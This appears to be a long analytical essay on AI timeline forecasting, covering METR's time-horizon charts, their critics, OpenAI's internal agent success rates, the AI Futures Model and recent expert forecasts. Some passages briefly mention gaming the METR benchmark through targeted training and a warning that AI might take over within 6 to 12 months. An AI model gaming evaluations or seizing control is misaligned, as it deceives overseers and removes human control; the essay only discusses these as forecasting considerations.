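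No model scored above 30% on the messier half of METR's tasks. Nathan Witkin, in *Against the METR graph*, argues that METR should have made this its main result, because those tasks are closer to what software engineers do. The newest models in that comparison date from early 2025, so the 30% figure is badly out of date. His point about realism holds up better, because even METR's messiest tasks are tidier than a research project. Similar growth at messiness scores of 2 and 6 is weak evidence about growth at 12. Lee describes tasks at that end of the scale as ones where nobody is sure at first what needs doing, the goal changes along the way, and people still disagree afterwards about whether someone did them well.

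Expert review is also harder to pass than automatic tests. In August 2025 METR reported giving Claude 3.7 Sonnet 18 jobs from large open-source projects. The model's code passed the projects' own tests on 38% of the jobs, but METR's reviewers found no solution that was usable as it stood. Typical faults were missing tests, poor formatting and hard-to-maintain code. Even the solutions that passed would have needed about 26 minutes of human repair on average, roughly a third of the time people took to do a whole job.

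METR later asked project maintainers to review AI solutions to problems from SWE-bench, a widely used programming test. The maintainers would have rejected about half of the solutions that had passed the automated tests. The blog emptysqua.re calls this result cautionary. METR pointed out that the AI, unlike a human contributor, had no chance to revise its work after criticism.

A modest cut in the success rate can shorten the horizon sharply. Suppose an AI has a 50% horizon of 27 hours on tests and a slope β of 1. If experts reject a quarter of the work that passes, the AI needs a 67% pass rate to produce acceptable work half the time, and its horizon falls to 13.5 hours. If they reject half of it at every task length, the AI has no 50% horizon, because it would have to pass every test. These results make the AI sound less useful than it is, since much of the rejected work is nearly right,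 though someone still has to find the faults.

According to the blog emptysqua.re, the most important question about a month-long task is whether a program can check the answer. For tasks that a program can check, the blog forecasts that AI will succeed half the time within five years, which is later than METR's trend suggests but close to it. For other tasks, the trend is a poor guide.

### How horizons differ between fields

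METR's time horizons in mathematics are about as long as those in software. Horizons for using a computer by sight are 40 to 100 times shorter, which METR (2026) attributes partly to poor perception. METR also estimates that Claude Sonnet 4.5's horizon for making coffee in the real world is about two minutes.

A gap of 40 to 100 times between the horizons for software and visual computer use amounts to 5.3 to 6.6 doublings. If computer use improves as fast as software, AI would reach any given horizon in computer use 19 to 24 months after reaching it in software. METR's comparison found similar growth in the two, but much slower growth for Tesla's self-driving system, at about 0.6 doublings a year. At that rate, closing a gap of the same size would take 9 to 11 years. A forecaster who wants a date for AI that matches experts at most intellectual work therefore has to decide which of the weak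 fields count as intellectual work.

The time horizon may not mean much for some kinds of work. OpenAI saw no clear tendency for models to fail more often on longer jobs in SWE-Lancer, a benchmark built from freelance software jobs. Without such a tendency, there is no particular task length at which success falls to 50%.

### Why hour-long horizons did not automate hour-long jobs

By spring 2025, the best AI could complete hour-long software tasks about half the time, but people were still writing emails, most of which take less than an hour. In a May 2025 essay, Epoch AI gave three main reasons for this.

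A forecast can depend heavily on which field the forecaster measures. A rough calculation by Tamay Besiroglu, cited by Epoch AI, gives computers hour-long or even day-long horizons at chess in the early 1990s, but nobody would now use that result to predict when computers could run an office. By some measures, only about 35% of the tasks in the American economy can be done remotely, and software is a small part of those. AI performance was uneven even among computer tasks. On OSWorld, a test of simple operations that took people a median of 112 seconds, people scored about 73% and the best AI of the time scored a little over 40%.

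Employers also need AI to succeed more than half the time. At 80% reliability, the one-hour horizon of early 2025 shrank to about 15 minutes, and extending the curve to 99% gave less than a minute. By the same arithmetic, a 27-hour horizon would shrink to about 16 minutes at 99%, although nobody has enough data to measure reliability that high. METR's human testers also failed about half of the hour-long tasks. But Epoch AI notes that many gave up out of boredom or lacked the right expertise, so their failure rate is a poor guide to how often professionals would fail.

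In *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, Marcus objects that the chart's 16-hour figure for Claude Mythos Preview is based on a 50% success rate, which he calls a low bar. How low it is depends on how serious a failure would be. A programmer can discard bad code and ask for another attempt, but passengers in a self-driving car can't undo a bad drive.

Epoch AI's third reason is that real tasks come in bundles. An AI could write a good reply to a job offer, but it wouldn't know whether the recipient wanted the job or was free on Tuesday. Access to a calendar would show whether the recipient was free, but finding out whether they wanted the job might require a record of private conversations, which would raise privacy problems. An AI that could do every one-second task still couldn't run the whole economy, even though any job can be broken down into seconds, because doing a job also requires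 knowing which task comes next.

An hour-long time horizon on METR's tests is not evidence that AI can do an hour of anyone's job. Epoch AI puts more weight on how fast the horizon is growing than on its current length, which is sensible as long as reliability and access to context improve along with the test scores.

### The people and tasks behind the human times

Witkin also criticizes the data, starting with HCAST, the collection that supplied most of METR's longer tasks. About a third of the full HCAST collection has public solutions online, so AI models may have seen them in training. METR used 46 groups of HCAST tasks, and Witkin matched 35 of them to their published descriptions. Of those 35, eleven had public solutions and another ten used public tasks without public solutions, so 60% had some risk of contamination.

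If a model remembers part of an answer, its success overstates what it could do on a new problem. The drop in Claude Opus 4.6's horizon without the public tasks suggests this effect may be large, but the drop was less than one doubling, or about three months of progress at the current pace.

Deliberate training on similar tasks could distort the results more than leaked answers would. *How to game the METR plot* observes that most HCAST tasks of 1.5 to 3.5 hours are cybersecurity puzzles or machine-learning engineering. A company could write or buy practice problems of these types, and OpenAI has openly targeted such skills. Unlike a leaked answer, this training would give a model a real skill, but its measured time horizon could then grow faster than its ability at other work, which would make the trend steeper as well as higher.

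Witkin objects most strongly to METR's measurements of how long people take to complete the tasks. METR recruited 140 people, mainly through its staff's professional contacts, and the original study had only about three successful timings for each HCAST task. Witkin says this group is too small and unrepresentative to show how long software engineers take in general. That's true, and it would invalidate the results if METR wanted the average for the profession. But a forecaster mostly needs consistent measurements, and ErnestScribbler found that errors as large as the typical difference between two people hardly changed the doubling time.

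Pay is another problem, because it gave testers little reason to hurry unless they had a chance of finishing first. METR paid them $50 to $100 an hour, so they earned more by taking longer. Those who succeeded also got a bonus of half their hourly rate multiplied by the average time for the task, and the fastest got a further bonus twice as large. On a task that averages four hours, a tester on $100 an hour who finishes first in three hours earns $300 in wages and $600 in bonuses. If the same tester takes five hours and succeeds but isn't the fastest, they earn $500 in wages and a $200 bonus.

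Epoch AI worries that the same scheme also created the opposite incentive, to guess quickly or abandon a hard task for a better-paid one. Slow work makes tasks look longer than they are. METR's times exclude people who gave up, which makes hard tasks look shorter. Nobody knows which effect is larger. Either would change the slope only if it grew with task length, and the longest tasks have the fewest timings. Fox, in *The METR Chart and Exponential AI Progress*, notes that one of the study's authors has defended its central findings against criticism of the method. Witkin's conclusion that we can learn almost nothing from the benchmark goes well beyond his evidence.

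### Success rates inside OpenAI and Google

Records of AI at work avoid many of these problems, and two companies published such records in autumn 2026. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), published in September, covers tasks that the company's researchers gave to coding agents from January to July. An AI classifier judged whether each attempt succeeded and estimated how long a person would have taken. OpenAI excluded uncertain outcomes and any data point with fewer than 50 sessions or 50 users. Over the last six months of the record, people stepped in at least once in more than half of the successful tasks of four to eight hours.

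OpenAI's second *Research acceleration* report (2026), published in November, uses a revised method and covers the period to October. It reports that agents completed 46% of two-to-four-hour tasks without human help, up from 23% in March, and 35% of four-to-eight-hour tasks, up from 13%. Agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs, but at 35% of those that involved launching them and 25% of those that involved writing code for the systems that run finished models. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* gives success rates for broader categories, including 69% for communication, 58% for analysis and, at the low end, 43% for building research infrastructure.

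The technologist and novelist Ramez Naam uses these figures to argue against the forecasters in *The Real World vs the Graphs* (November 2026). He estimates the task length at which agents inside the companies succeed 80% of the time, and gets about 9 minutes at Google, from a chart published with its Gemini Argon model, and 16 minutes at OpenAI. The OpenAI figure is higher than the company's own data implies because Naam adjusts for failures that he blames on ambiguous or impossible requests and on broken tools.

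Naam compares these real horizons with the 80% horizons implied by the models' scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). The implied horizons are 33 times longer than OpenAI's real one and 41 times longer than Google's. The horizon in the original *AI 2027* scenario is more than 100 times too long. He adds that OpenAI's real horizon grew much more slowly between June and October than *AI 2027* or an extension of METR's trend would predict, so the gap is widening.

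Part of the difference in level comes from different ways of measuring task length. METR's times are for skilled people new to the project, and Naam accepts that an expert in the field might be up to ten times faster. That would leave a gap of three or four times, or six or seven months of progress. Even the full 33 times is only five doublings, or a year and a half. Naam himself says that exponential growth closes gaps like this, so his case depends mainly on the growth rate.

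The evidence is also weakest for the growth rate. Google's chart covers a single period, so it cannot be used to measure growth. Naam's comparison for OpenAI covers only four months and uses the 80% threshold, and the choice of threshold matters a lot. As a rough check, one can draw METR's type of curve through OpenAI's two published success rates for each month, placing them at 2.8 and 5.7 hours, the geometric midpoints of the two ranges.

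| | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Success on tasks of 2–4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| Success on tasks of 4–8 hours | 13% | 35% |
| Implied 50% horizon | 51 minutes | 2 h 13 min |
| Implied 80% horizon | 13 minutes | 16 minutes |

By this calculation, the 50% horizon doubled about every five months, somewhat slower than METR's 3.6 months, while the 80% horizon barely changed. The 80% figures are not very reliable because they are extrapolations to tasks far shorter than those in the table. But they show how the same records can support both "AI is improving quickly at long tasks" and "reliable AI is barely improving".

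One explanation is that some failures have little to do with task length. If a request is unclear or the agent can't reach a file it needs, a ten-minute job fails as easily as a ten-hour one. A steady share of such failures would keep the 80% horizon short even while long tasks got much easier. Naam's adjustment is meant to remove these failures, and he says his conclusions hold despite the uncertainty in it.

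According to Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la mitad de las tareas* (2026), OpenAI also warns that some of the improvement may be due to researchers changing which tasks they delegate. If researchers have learned to pick tasks that suit the agents, true progress has been slower than it appears in the table. But the September report describes researchers delegating more high-level work as they come to trust the agents, which would make progress look slower than it is.

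Richard Hanania cites Naam's chart in *The Frontier Is Much More Jagged Than You Think* to answer a critic who had used METR's trend and the ECI to argue for very short timelines. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) is also cautious. It finds no significant acceleration of the AI research process as a whole, though AI is automating some parts of it.

Naam makes a good case that test horizons greatly overstate what AI can reliably do unaided, even at AI companies. His evidence that the gap will keep growing is weaker. A forecaster could reasonably move dates for reliable, unsupervised research a year or two later, and give more probability to much later dates in case the gap does keep growing.

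### METR's trials with programmers

A high success rate doesn't prove that AI saves time, because people still have to write instructions, wait and check the result. METR tested this in early 2025 and found that AI tools slowed programmers down by 19%. Sixteen experienced programmers supplied 246 tasks from large open-source projects they knew well, and METR decided at random whether they could use AI on each one. The programmers expected AI to cut their working time by 24%, and afterwards they still thought it had cut that time by 20%.

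At that time the best AI had a time horizon of about an hour on METR's tests. The trial shows that such a figure could mean little for people working on code they knew thoroughly. That knowledge gave them an advantage that METR's timed contractors lacked, and they also had to turn working code into code that met their projects' high standards.

That result is from early 2025, and the tools have changed a great deal since. METR began a second trial later that year and reported on it in a February 2026 update. Programmers from the first trial finished 18% faster with AI (interval: 38% faster to 9% slower), and new recruits finished 4% faster (15% faster to 9% slower). Both intervals include zero, so AI may have made no difference in either group.

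METR believes the true saving was larger. Between 30% and 50% of the programmers said they had held some tasks back from the trial because they didn't want to do them without AI. The trial therefore lost many of the tasks where AI would have helped most. It also had problems with pay and with people running several agents at once. The best-controlled evidence on real work had become hard to collect just as the tools became useful, and METR decided to redesign the experiment.

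### Slow adoption outside the labs, fast adoption inside

Even if AI could do real work reliably, hospitals, courts and factories would take time to reorganise around it. Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan made this argument in *AI as Normal Technology*, and in November 2026 they joined Rishi Bommasani in launching STABL, a research organisation based on the same view. In Normal Tech's *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, they explain that they expect the speed of human and organisational change to limit AI's effects more than progress in capability will.

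Kapoor and his colleagues call AI transformative and criticise people who treat existing professions and rules as fixed. They also reject what they call technological determinism, the belief that superintelligence will overcome every obstacle. They attribute this belief to many AI company chiefs and some of the industry's fiercest critics. Their main example is medicine, where AI may find promising drugs much faster but clinical trials still take years. They then ask how to make trials faster, perhaps by replacing some of them with computer simulation, and which regulations would have to change first.

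This account is persuasive for drug development and most of the economy. It is less persuasive about when powerful AI will exist, because the first organisations that need to adopt AI for research are the ones that build it. An AI lab needn't wait for a regulator or a supplier, and its staff can use a new model months before the public. The Indian Express notes that the acceleration METR found at Anthropic came largely from models the company had not released.

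OpenAI's figures suggest that a lab can adopt AI quickly. By October 2026 its median researcher was using $2,400 worth of AI a day at list prices, 62% more than in September, and the heaviest tenth were using at least $23,000. Infobae reports that each researcher was running the equivalent of 5.7 working days of agent time per calendar day, eleven times as much as in May. In a small internal poll, 27 of 28 researchers preferred the newest internal model to a mid-career engineer equipped with a model from 2024. These figures measure use and enthusiasm, and METR's first trial showed that enthusiasm can be mistaken.

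If most companies took ten years to reorganise around AI while the labs took a few months, research inside the labs could go through many cycles of improvement before the wider economy changed much. Slow adoption elsewhere would delay powerful AI mainly by reducing the revenue that pays for chips. It would also delay many of the benefits and some of the harms, but not harms an AI could cause without anyone's cooperation, such as breaking into computer systems.

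The gap between tests and real work matters more to the forecast than the gap between real work and adoption. Naam's data challenges short timelines more directly than the delays in medicine do, because it comes from inside the labs. OpenAI's account of its own research describes the same weaknesses. Researchers who worked on the main training of GPT-6 Astra credited people with all of its central ideas. For GPT-6.2 Astra, two months later, some said they had developed ideas in conversation with Codex, the company's coding agent, and one credited it with key insights. Others complained that agents lack "research taste" and produce sloppy work that needs close checking.

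OpenAI says it has already built an automated "research intern" able to carry out well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. The limit to well-defined tasks matters, because in October its agents succeeded on their own at only 35% of ordinary research tasks of four to eight hours. The company aims to have an automated researcher by March 2028. This requires AI that can also handle badly defined tasks, including deciding which tasks are worth doing. In August, high-level planning was still a minimal share of its agents' output.

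## How trends become probabilities for particular years

OpenAI's target date of March 2028 for an automated researcher doesn't include a probability, and neither does a trend line. To turn a trend line into a forecast such as "60% by the end of 2028", a forecaster has to choose a milestone, decide what measured level corresponds to it, allow for changes in the slope, and account for the uncertainty in all three. Many forecasters start from the same few charts, so much of their disagreement comes from these later steps.

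### Choosing a milestone and finding it on the chart

Anthropic predicted powerful AI by early 2027. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* had to define "powerful AI" clearly enough to test the prediction. It then considered what AI would need to achieve along the way and concluded that the prediction would probably fail. Its author gave Anthropic some credit for making a prediction, but wished the company had been more precise and had named intermediate steps.

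Even a precise milestone doesn't correspond to a single time horizon, because an AI's horizon depends on the type of task. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* estimates that the 50% time horizon on software tasks that are easy and cheap to check is about 20 times longer than on the tasks METR uses for its chart. On randomly chosen jobs inside AI companies, the horizon is a half to a third as long as on METR's tasks. The same AI can therefore have horizons that differ by a factor of 40 to 60. If two forecasters agree that a month-long horizon is enough for some milestone, but one means easily checked tasks and the other means ordinary company work, their dates will be 19 to 21 months apart at the current doubling time.

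### Inside the AI Futures Model

The AI Futures Model combines all the steps in one calculation. Kokotajlo, Lifland and their colleagues released it in December 2025 and describe it in *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025). The model replaces calendar time with effective compute, which is training compute multiplied by software efficiency. If a company triples its training compute and its methods need half as much compute for the same result, its effective compute grows sixfold.

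The trend is plotted against effective compute instead of dates because the passing of time doesn't improve AI by itself. A line drawn against dates doesn't account for a chip shortage, which would slow the growth of effective compute and delay every milestone, or for AI taking over more of the research, which would bring the milestones forward.

Each run of the model starts by projecting how much compute and how many researchers the leading AI company will have, and uses this to project how fast its effective compute will grow. The run also assumes a relationship between effective compute and METR's time horizon, and a time horizon long enough for Automated Coder. Together these give the effective compute that Automated Coder requires and the date when the company reaches it. The authors repeat the run many times, each time drawing new values for the uncertain numbers from ranges they find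 plausible. If 30% of the runs reach Automated Coder by the end of 2029, the model gives a 30% probability of reaching it by then. Only some of the ranges come from data, and the authors call the rest intuitive guesses.

This calculation uses a more exact definition of Automated Coder than the one about layoffs. With 5% of the company's compute and no human programmers, the AI must keep the project moving as fast as human programmers could without any AI.

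The next stage depends on research taste, the skill of choosing directions, picking experiments and learning from the results. Automating coding lets a company run its experiments sooner, and better taste helps it get more value from each one. Lifland's middle estimate in August 2026 was that the best researcher at a company gets four times as much value from an experiment as the median researcher. An AI that can code and also matches the best researcher's taste is a Superhuman AI Researcher (SAR). The time from Automated Coder to SAR depends on how much the automated coding speeds up research, how good the AI's taste already is, and how quickly that taste improves.

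Takeoff is the period after that, when AI does all the research. In the model it ends with superintelligence, meaning an AI that is ahead of the best humans by twice as much as the best humans are ahead of the median professional, at virtually all cognitive tasks. The speed of takeoff depends on a feedback loop that can either fade or run away. Let *b* be the time each doubling of research speed takes, divided by the time the previous doubling took, if only research taste improves. Progress runs away if *b* is below 1. With Lifland's middle estimates, *b* was about 1.2, so the loop fades. But *b* was below 1 in 38% of his runs and below 0.7 in 17%.

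More chips and better coding help too, so takeoff can be fast even when taste alone wouldn't sustain it. In 26% of Lifland's runs, AI went from Automated Coder to superintelligence within a year, and in 43% it did so within three years. He raised these figures to 30% and 60% for his own forecast, mainly because AI might also speed up the design and manufacture of chips. In the model, early arrival tends to go with fast takeoff, since strong automation produces both. Kokotajlo isn't sure about this link, because companies will have far more compute if AI arrives late, which could make takeoff extremely fast.

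The dates depend heavily on the model's design. With Lifland's middle estimates, the December 2025 version put a superhuman coder (a slightly stronger milestone than Automated Coder) five years later than the model behind *AI 2027* had. About two of those years came from assuming that early AI speeds up research less, partly because the older model had a bug. Another year came from assuming slower growth in compute and staff, and another from counting the compute that experiments need. Revised estimates of other parameters, mostly about the time horizon, added the fifth year. These changes to the model mattered more than new evidence about AI. After his own adjustments, Lifland's 80% interval for Automated Coder ran from the middle of 2027 to 2085.

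### One parameter and two decades

One parameter sets how much the effective compute needed to double the time horizon grows with each doubling. Changing this parameter alone can move the forecast for Automated Coder from 2028 to 2050.

A simplified version in calendar time shows why. If the next doubling takes *d* months and each later one takes *r* times as long as the one before, then *n* doublings take

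d × (1 − r^n) / (1 − r)

months. (When *r* is exactly 1, the answer is just *n* × *d*.) In December 2025, Claude Opus 4.5 had an 80% horizon of 27 minutes. Kokotajlo thought Automated Coder would need an 80% horizon of about three years of work, which is 13.7 doublings longer, and his middle estimate for the current doubling time was 5.5 months. The middle column of the table uses these numbers.

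| Each doubling takes | Date, starting from December 2025 | Date, starting from November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 20% less time than the last | Early 2028 | Early 2028 |
| 10% less | Mid-2029 | Autumn 2028 |
| The same | Spring 2032 | Mid-2029 |
| 10% more | Spring 2038 | Late 2030 |
| 20% more | Mid-2051 | Early 2033 |

With 13.7 doublings to go, a small change in the time each one takes compounds many times. If each doubling took 20% longer than the one before, the last full doubling would take about four years.

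In the right-hand column, fewer doublings remain. It uses METR's doubling time of 3.6 months and an 80% horizon of four hours, which is a guess based on the 27-hour horizon at 50% and the usual gap between the two. The target is also lower because, according to the AI Futures Project, Kokotajlo cut his requirement from three years to one in April 2026 after Claude Opus 4.6 impressed him. The spread between the top and bottom rows falls from 23 years to five. Some of that is due to the lower requirement, since the bottom row would be 2035 with the old one, but most is due to the progress AI has already made toward the target.

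The theoretical argument for *r* below 1 is that the horizon must eventually become infinite, which requires successive doublings to take less time. Kokotajlo accepted this in December 2025, but he didn't think the recent speed-up was the start of that process, because other benchmarks had sped up at the same time and there is no theoretical reason to expect those to become infinite. He thought the rapid expansion of reinforcement learning was a more likely cause. Because a speed-up can be explained in different ways, *r* is hard to estimate from past data.

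### What uplift and revenue added

In August 2026 the AI Futures Project added two other ways to locate Automated Coder. The authors like coding uplift best. This is the factor by which AI speeds up a company's programmers, so an uplift of 1 means no help at all. The simple version assumes that the part above 1 grows exponentially:

U(t) − 1 = (U₀ − 1) × 2^(t/d)

Here *U₀* is today's uplift and *d* is the doubling time of the excess. Kokotajlo put uplift at 2 today and 20 at Automated Coder, with a doubling time of five months. The excess then has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes 4.2 doublings, or 21 months.

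His figure for today's uplift is the weakest of the three. METR's second trial with programmers suggested an uplift between 1.04 and 1.2, although METR thought selection had biased this estimate downwards. Anthropic's staff reported an uplift of 4 in an April survey.

| Uplift in August 2026 | Doublings to an uplift of 20 | Automated Coder |
|---|---|---|
| 1.04 (METR's trial, low end) | 8.9 | Spring 2030 |
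| 2 (Kokotajlo) | 4.2 | Spring 2028 |
| 4 (Anthropic's staff) | 2.7 | Autumn 2027 |

These starting points are very far apart, yet the dates differ by less than three years. A target speed-up is also easier to defend than a target time horizon. Setting the speed-up for Automated Coder at 20 instead of 32 (the full model's middle value) changes the date by only about four months, whereas nobody knows whether Automated Coder needs a horizon of one month or a hundred years.

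The doubling time comes mostly from surveys. Anthropic's staff reported an uplift of 1.25 and then, seven months later, of 4. The excess over 1 had grown twelvefold, doubling about every two months. Kokotajlo and his colleagues lengthened the doubling time to 3.5 months because Claude Mythos Preview was above Anthropic's usual trend, and Kokotajlo himself used five months in deference to colleagues who thought growth was slower. People tend to overrate how much AI helps them. If they exaggerate the excess by the same factor each time, the doubling time is still right, but if the exaggeration has grown, it is too short.

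The revenue method fits the leading AI company's sales to the Epoch Capabilities Index. Sales have grown about tenfold for every 15-point rise in the index. The forecasters guess what the company would be earning when Automated Coder arrives, convert that to an index score and see when the model reaches that score. Sales also depend on prices and on how many chips a company sets aside for customers. The forecasters expected growth to slow from Anthropic's tenfold a year to between five- and sevenfold.

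Each author then weights the three methods and mixes the results. Kokotajlo was struck that all three independently gave him almost the same date, but they aren't very independent, because one person guessed the inputs to all of them and they share the same projections of compute and staff. The authors tried not to look at the results while choosing their numbers, but concede they may have leaned towards what they already believed.

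The last step is to adjust the model's results by judgement. Brendan Halstead, the third author, got a 70% chance of Automated Coder by January 2030 and nearly 90% by January 2035 from the model. He thought this was too confident and cut the figures to 60% and 80%. He also set a minimum takeoff of six months in a quarter of the runs, to allow for unforeseen delays.

### The November revision

METR then estimated a larger speed-up at Anthropic than the model had predicted. It put the company's overall speed-up at about 1.9 and guessed that AI accounted for 80% of the increase, which implies an AI-driven speed-up of about 1.7 (1 + 0.8 × 0.9). Lifland and colleagues had published their forecasts less than three months earlier, and even the most aggressive, Kokotajlo's, put the probability of an AI-driven speed-up of 1.7 by November 2026 below 4%. Ryan Greenblatt had also expected less, between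 1.15 and 1.3 for the year, according to *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*.

The revised forecast uses only the runs that matched METR's estimate and is based on when those runs reached SAR. The paper compares the result with those of several simpler methods.

| Method | Median or projected date for SAR |
|---|---|
| Model runs with an AI-driven speed-up of 1.7 in November 2026 | February 2027 |
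| Straight-line extension of AI's research taste | July or September 2027 |
| Extension of the uplift gained per point on the capabilities index | July or December 2027 |
| Extension of Anthropic's automation index | Late 2027 |
| Extension of the productivity that Anthropic's staff report | Mid-2028 |

The date of February 2027 is the least trustworthy. It comes from a small share of the runs of a model that had just failed, and the filter treats the speed-up of 1.7 as known, although METR wouldn't have been surprised by an overall speed-up anywhere from 1.3 to 3. Also requiring a speed-up of 1.2 in May moved the date later, because the remaining runs were accelerating less sharply. The other methods don't need the model to be right, and most of them leave out any further speed-up from automation, so their agreement on the second half of 2027 or the first half of 2028 deserves more weight.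 But almost all of them rely on data from one company. 凤凰网's *前OpenAI研究员改口* (2026) points out that the public evidence for the 1.7 is much thinner than the evidence for the rise in benchmark scores behind it.

Lifland and colleagues looked for the model's mistake but reached no firm conclusion. They published quickly because they thought the matter was urgent, and warned that the work might contain errors, though probably none large enough to change the main result.

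### Current forecasts and their milestones

In the November update, every author thinks SAR will probably arrive in 2027, and they give Top-Expert-Dominating AI (TED-AI) a 35–65% chance of arriving before 2028. Lifland's median for SAR had been about 2030. These forecasts assume that nobody deliberately slows AI down by much, a condition that news reports tend to leave out. If someone gives SAR a 60% chance of arriving in 2027 without such a slowdown and a 10% chance with one, and thinks a slowdown is 25% likely, their overall probability should be about 48%.

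Zvi Mowshowitz puts the chance of SAR in 2027 at a little under 50%, and he would be surprised but not shocked if nothing close to it existed by the end of 2028. He worries that some people now treat superintelligence in 2027 as the expected course of events. He also distinguishes several kinds of timeline, including the time until a capability exists, until it affects the physical world, and until people can no longer change the outcome. The alignment researcher Paul Christiano recently warned that AI might take over within 6 to 12 months. His warning concerns the last kind of timeline and describes a possibility, so it shouldn't be compared directly with a median date for SAR.

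Shane Legg, a co-founder of Google DeepMind, defines "minimal AGI" as a system that can do the cognitive tasks that most people typically do. To qualify, it must pass all such tasks, and then teams of people with full access to it must search for months without finding a weak point. A system that met the standard in late 2027 might therefore not be recognized until 2028. His "full AGI" covers the whole range of human thought, including new scientific theories and symphonies. The Decoder's *Deepmind co-founder Shane Legg sees 50 percent chance of "minimal AGI"* reports that he expected it three to six years after the minimal kind. CNA's *DeepMind co-founder warns AI capabilities must not outrun safety controls, FT reports* says he was still comfortable in September 2026 with even odds of minimal AGI by 2028. In November he raised this to 65% before 2028. Inc. Russia gives a run of AI results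 in mathematics and physics as the background to the change.

Demis Hassabis, who runs the company, uses "AGI" to mean something closer to Legg's full AGI. His definition covers every human cognitive ability, including the kind of invention that produced general relativity, and in January 2026 he added physical skills such as those of athletes. In October he said AGI was two to three years away, which *Google's AI chief says human-level AI could arrive by 2028*, in Tom's Guide, interprets as 2028 or 2029. If minimal AGI came at the end of 2027, Legg's estimate of the gap between minimal and full AGI would put full AGI between late 2030 and late 2033. So Hassabis probably expects full AGI sooner than Legg does, although Legg's headline date is earlier. Hassabis has acknowledged that he meant some of his urgent language to make governments and economists pay attention.

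Marcus accepts Hassabis's January definition in *Sir Demis Hassabis vs Sir Demis Hassabis* and says that nothing will meet it this decade. Croxton (2026) reports in *‘I was seriously wrong’* that the forecasting group Sentinel has moved its date for superhuman AI from 2031 to about 2028, and that other experts have also revised their forecasts.

Surveys and prediction platforms give later dates, but most of their figures are older, and the large survey of AI researchers dates from 2023. Sarma and colleagues note that the framing of a survey question can shift the answer by 10 to 15 years even when the definition stays the same. For example, researchers answer differently when asked for the probability by a certain year than when asked for the year that matches a certain probability. At the end of 2025, a combined estimate from Metaculus and Manifold gave even odds by 2030.

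Ege Erdil, a co-founder of Epoch AI, is among those who expect a longer wait. His median for the full automation of remote work was 2045, according to Toby Ord's essay for Forethought. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel was in between, with 2032 for an AI that learns any white-collar job as easily as a person does. Ramez Naam gives no single date in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, but his records of AI at work are the main current evidence for a later date.

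| Kind of milestone | Forecaster and date of forecast | What they forecast | Forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Automating AI research | AI Futures authors, November 2026 | SAR | Likely in 2027, without a deliberate slowdown |
| | Mowshowitz, November 2026 | SAR | Under 50% in 2027 |
| Matching typical people | Legg, November 2026 | Minimal AGI | 65% before 2028 |
| Matching the best people | AI Futures authors, November 2026 | TED-AI | 35–65% before 2028, without a deliberate slowdown |
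| | Hassabis, October 2026 | AGI with all human cognitive abilities | 2028 or 2029 |
| | Marcus, June 2026 | AGI by Hassabis's definition | Not this decade |
| Outperforming people at every task | AI researchers, 2023 survey | Unaided machines | Median 2047 |
| Superhuman AI | Sentinel, November 2026 | Superhuman AI | About 2028 |
| AGI by a platform's own criteria | Metaculus, early 2026 | AGI | Median about 2033 |
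| Effects on work or the world | Ord, early 2026 | Transformative AI | Median 2038 |
| | Erdil, reported early 2026 | Full automation of remote work | Median 2045 |

Comparing forecasts is safest when they are about the same kind of milestone. Hassabis and Marcus disagree, since they use the same definition and their dates don't overlap. Legg and Erdil may disagree less than the 18 years between their dates suggest, because an AI could match typical people at cognitive tasks long before companies had replaced every remote worker. Some of the gap between the survey and the other forecasts comes from the three years of news between them.

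### What Kokotajlo's median left out

Most of the forecasts in the table are single numbers, which leave out how uncertain the forecaster was. In early 2026, Kokotajlo's distribution for TED-AI peaked in 2028, with a median of 2030 and an 80% interval from 2027 to beyond 2050. The natural summary was "four years", which Ord thinks almost everyone would have understood as three to five years. Kokotajlo was giving a 10% chance of less than one year and another 10% of more than 25.

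Ord divides the distribution into American presidential terms.

| Presidential term | Chance that TED-AI arrives in it |
|---|---|
| Current, to January 2029 | 28% |
| Next, to January 2033 | 35% |
| The one after, to January 2037 | 13% |
| Later, or never | 24% |

The next term is the most likely time for AI to become much more powerful, but someone who planned only for that term would be wrong nearly two times in three. Ord imagines a policymaker who understands the distribution and says that the change could come next year or six terms from now. He thinks this is a fair summary, though it conveys less than the full distribution does.

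By these figures, if TED-AI had not arrived by January 2029, Kokotajlo should have raised his probability that it would arrive in the following term from 35% to 35/72, or 49%. He would therefore have had little reason to abandon the forecast just because 2028, the peak year, had passed without TED-AI.

His forecast has since moved much earlier. In April 2026 he brought his median for TED-AI forward by about a year and a half. By August he gave even odds of SAR before 2029, and in November he joined the others in expecting it in 2027. Early in the year he had given TED-AI a 27% chance of arriving by the end of 2028. In November even the least confident author gave it 35% by the end of 2027. The comparison isn't exact, because the authors have said clearly only since August that their forecasts assume development at full speed. But most of the change is real, and it took less than a year. The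 new dates are earlier than his old median but within his old 80% interval.

### Whether expert disagreement should widen a forecast

Ord argues that nearly everyone should have a broad distribution, for two reasons. First, well-informed people disagree, and anyone with a narrow range has to think it very unlikely that some of their equals understand the matter better, although Ord says this happens half the time. Second, many of the experts have broad distributions themselves. Ord's own 80% interval for transformative AI ran from three years to a hundred.

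The usual way to act on this is to average the experts' probabilities year by year. The variance of the result, its spread around the mean, has two parts:

total variance = average variance of the experts + variance of their means

When experts disagree on the mean date, the average of their distributions is wider than a typical expert's distribution. For example, if two forecasters each have a standard deviation of five years, and their means are 2030 and 2045, the average of their distributions has a standard deviation of about nine years.

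This only makes sense if the experts are equals who have seen the same evidence. Sarma and colleagues give Ord some support, finding that people with similar training, at the same organisations and with the same data, still reach very different conclusions. Where that is true, more reading won't remove the disagreement, and an outsider's forecast should be wider to reflect it. But a researcher's answer to a 2023 survey conflicts with the November forecasts partly because the researcher hadn't seen the next three years of progress, so it should get less weight.

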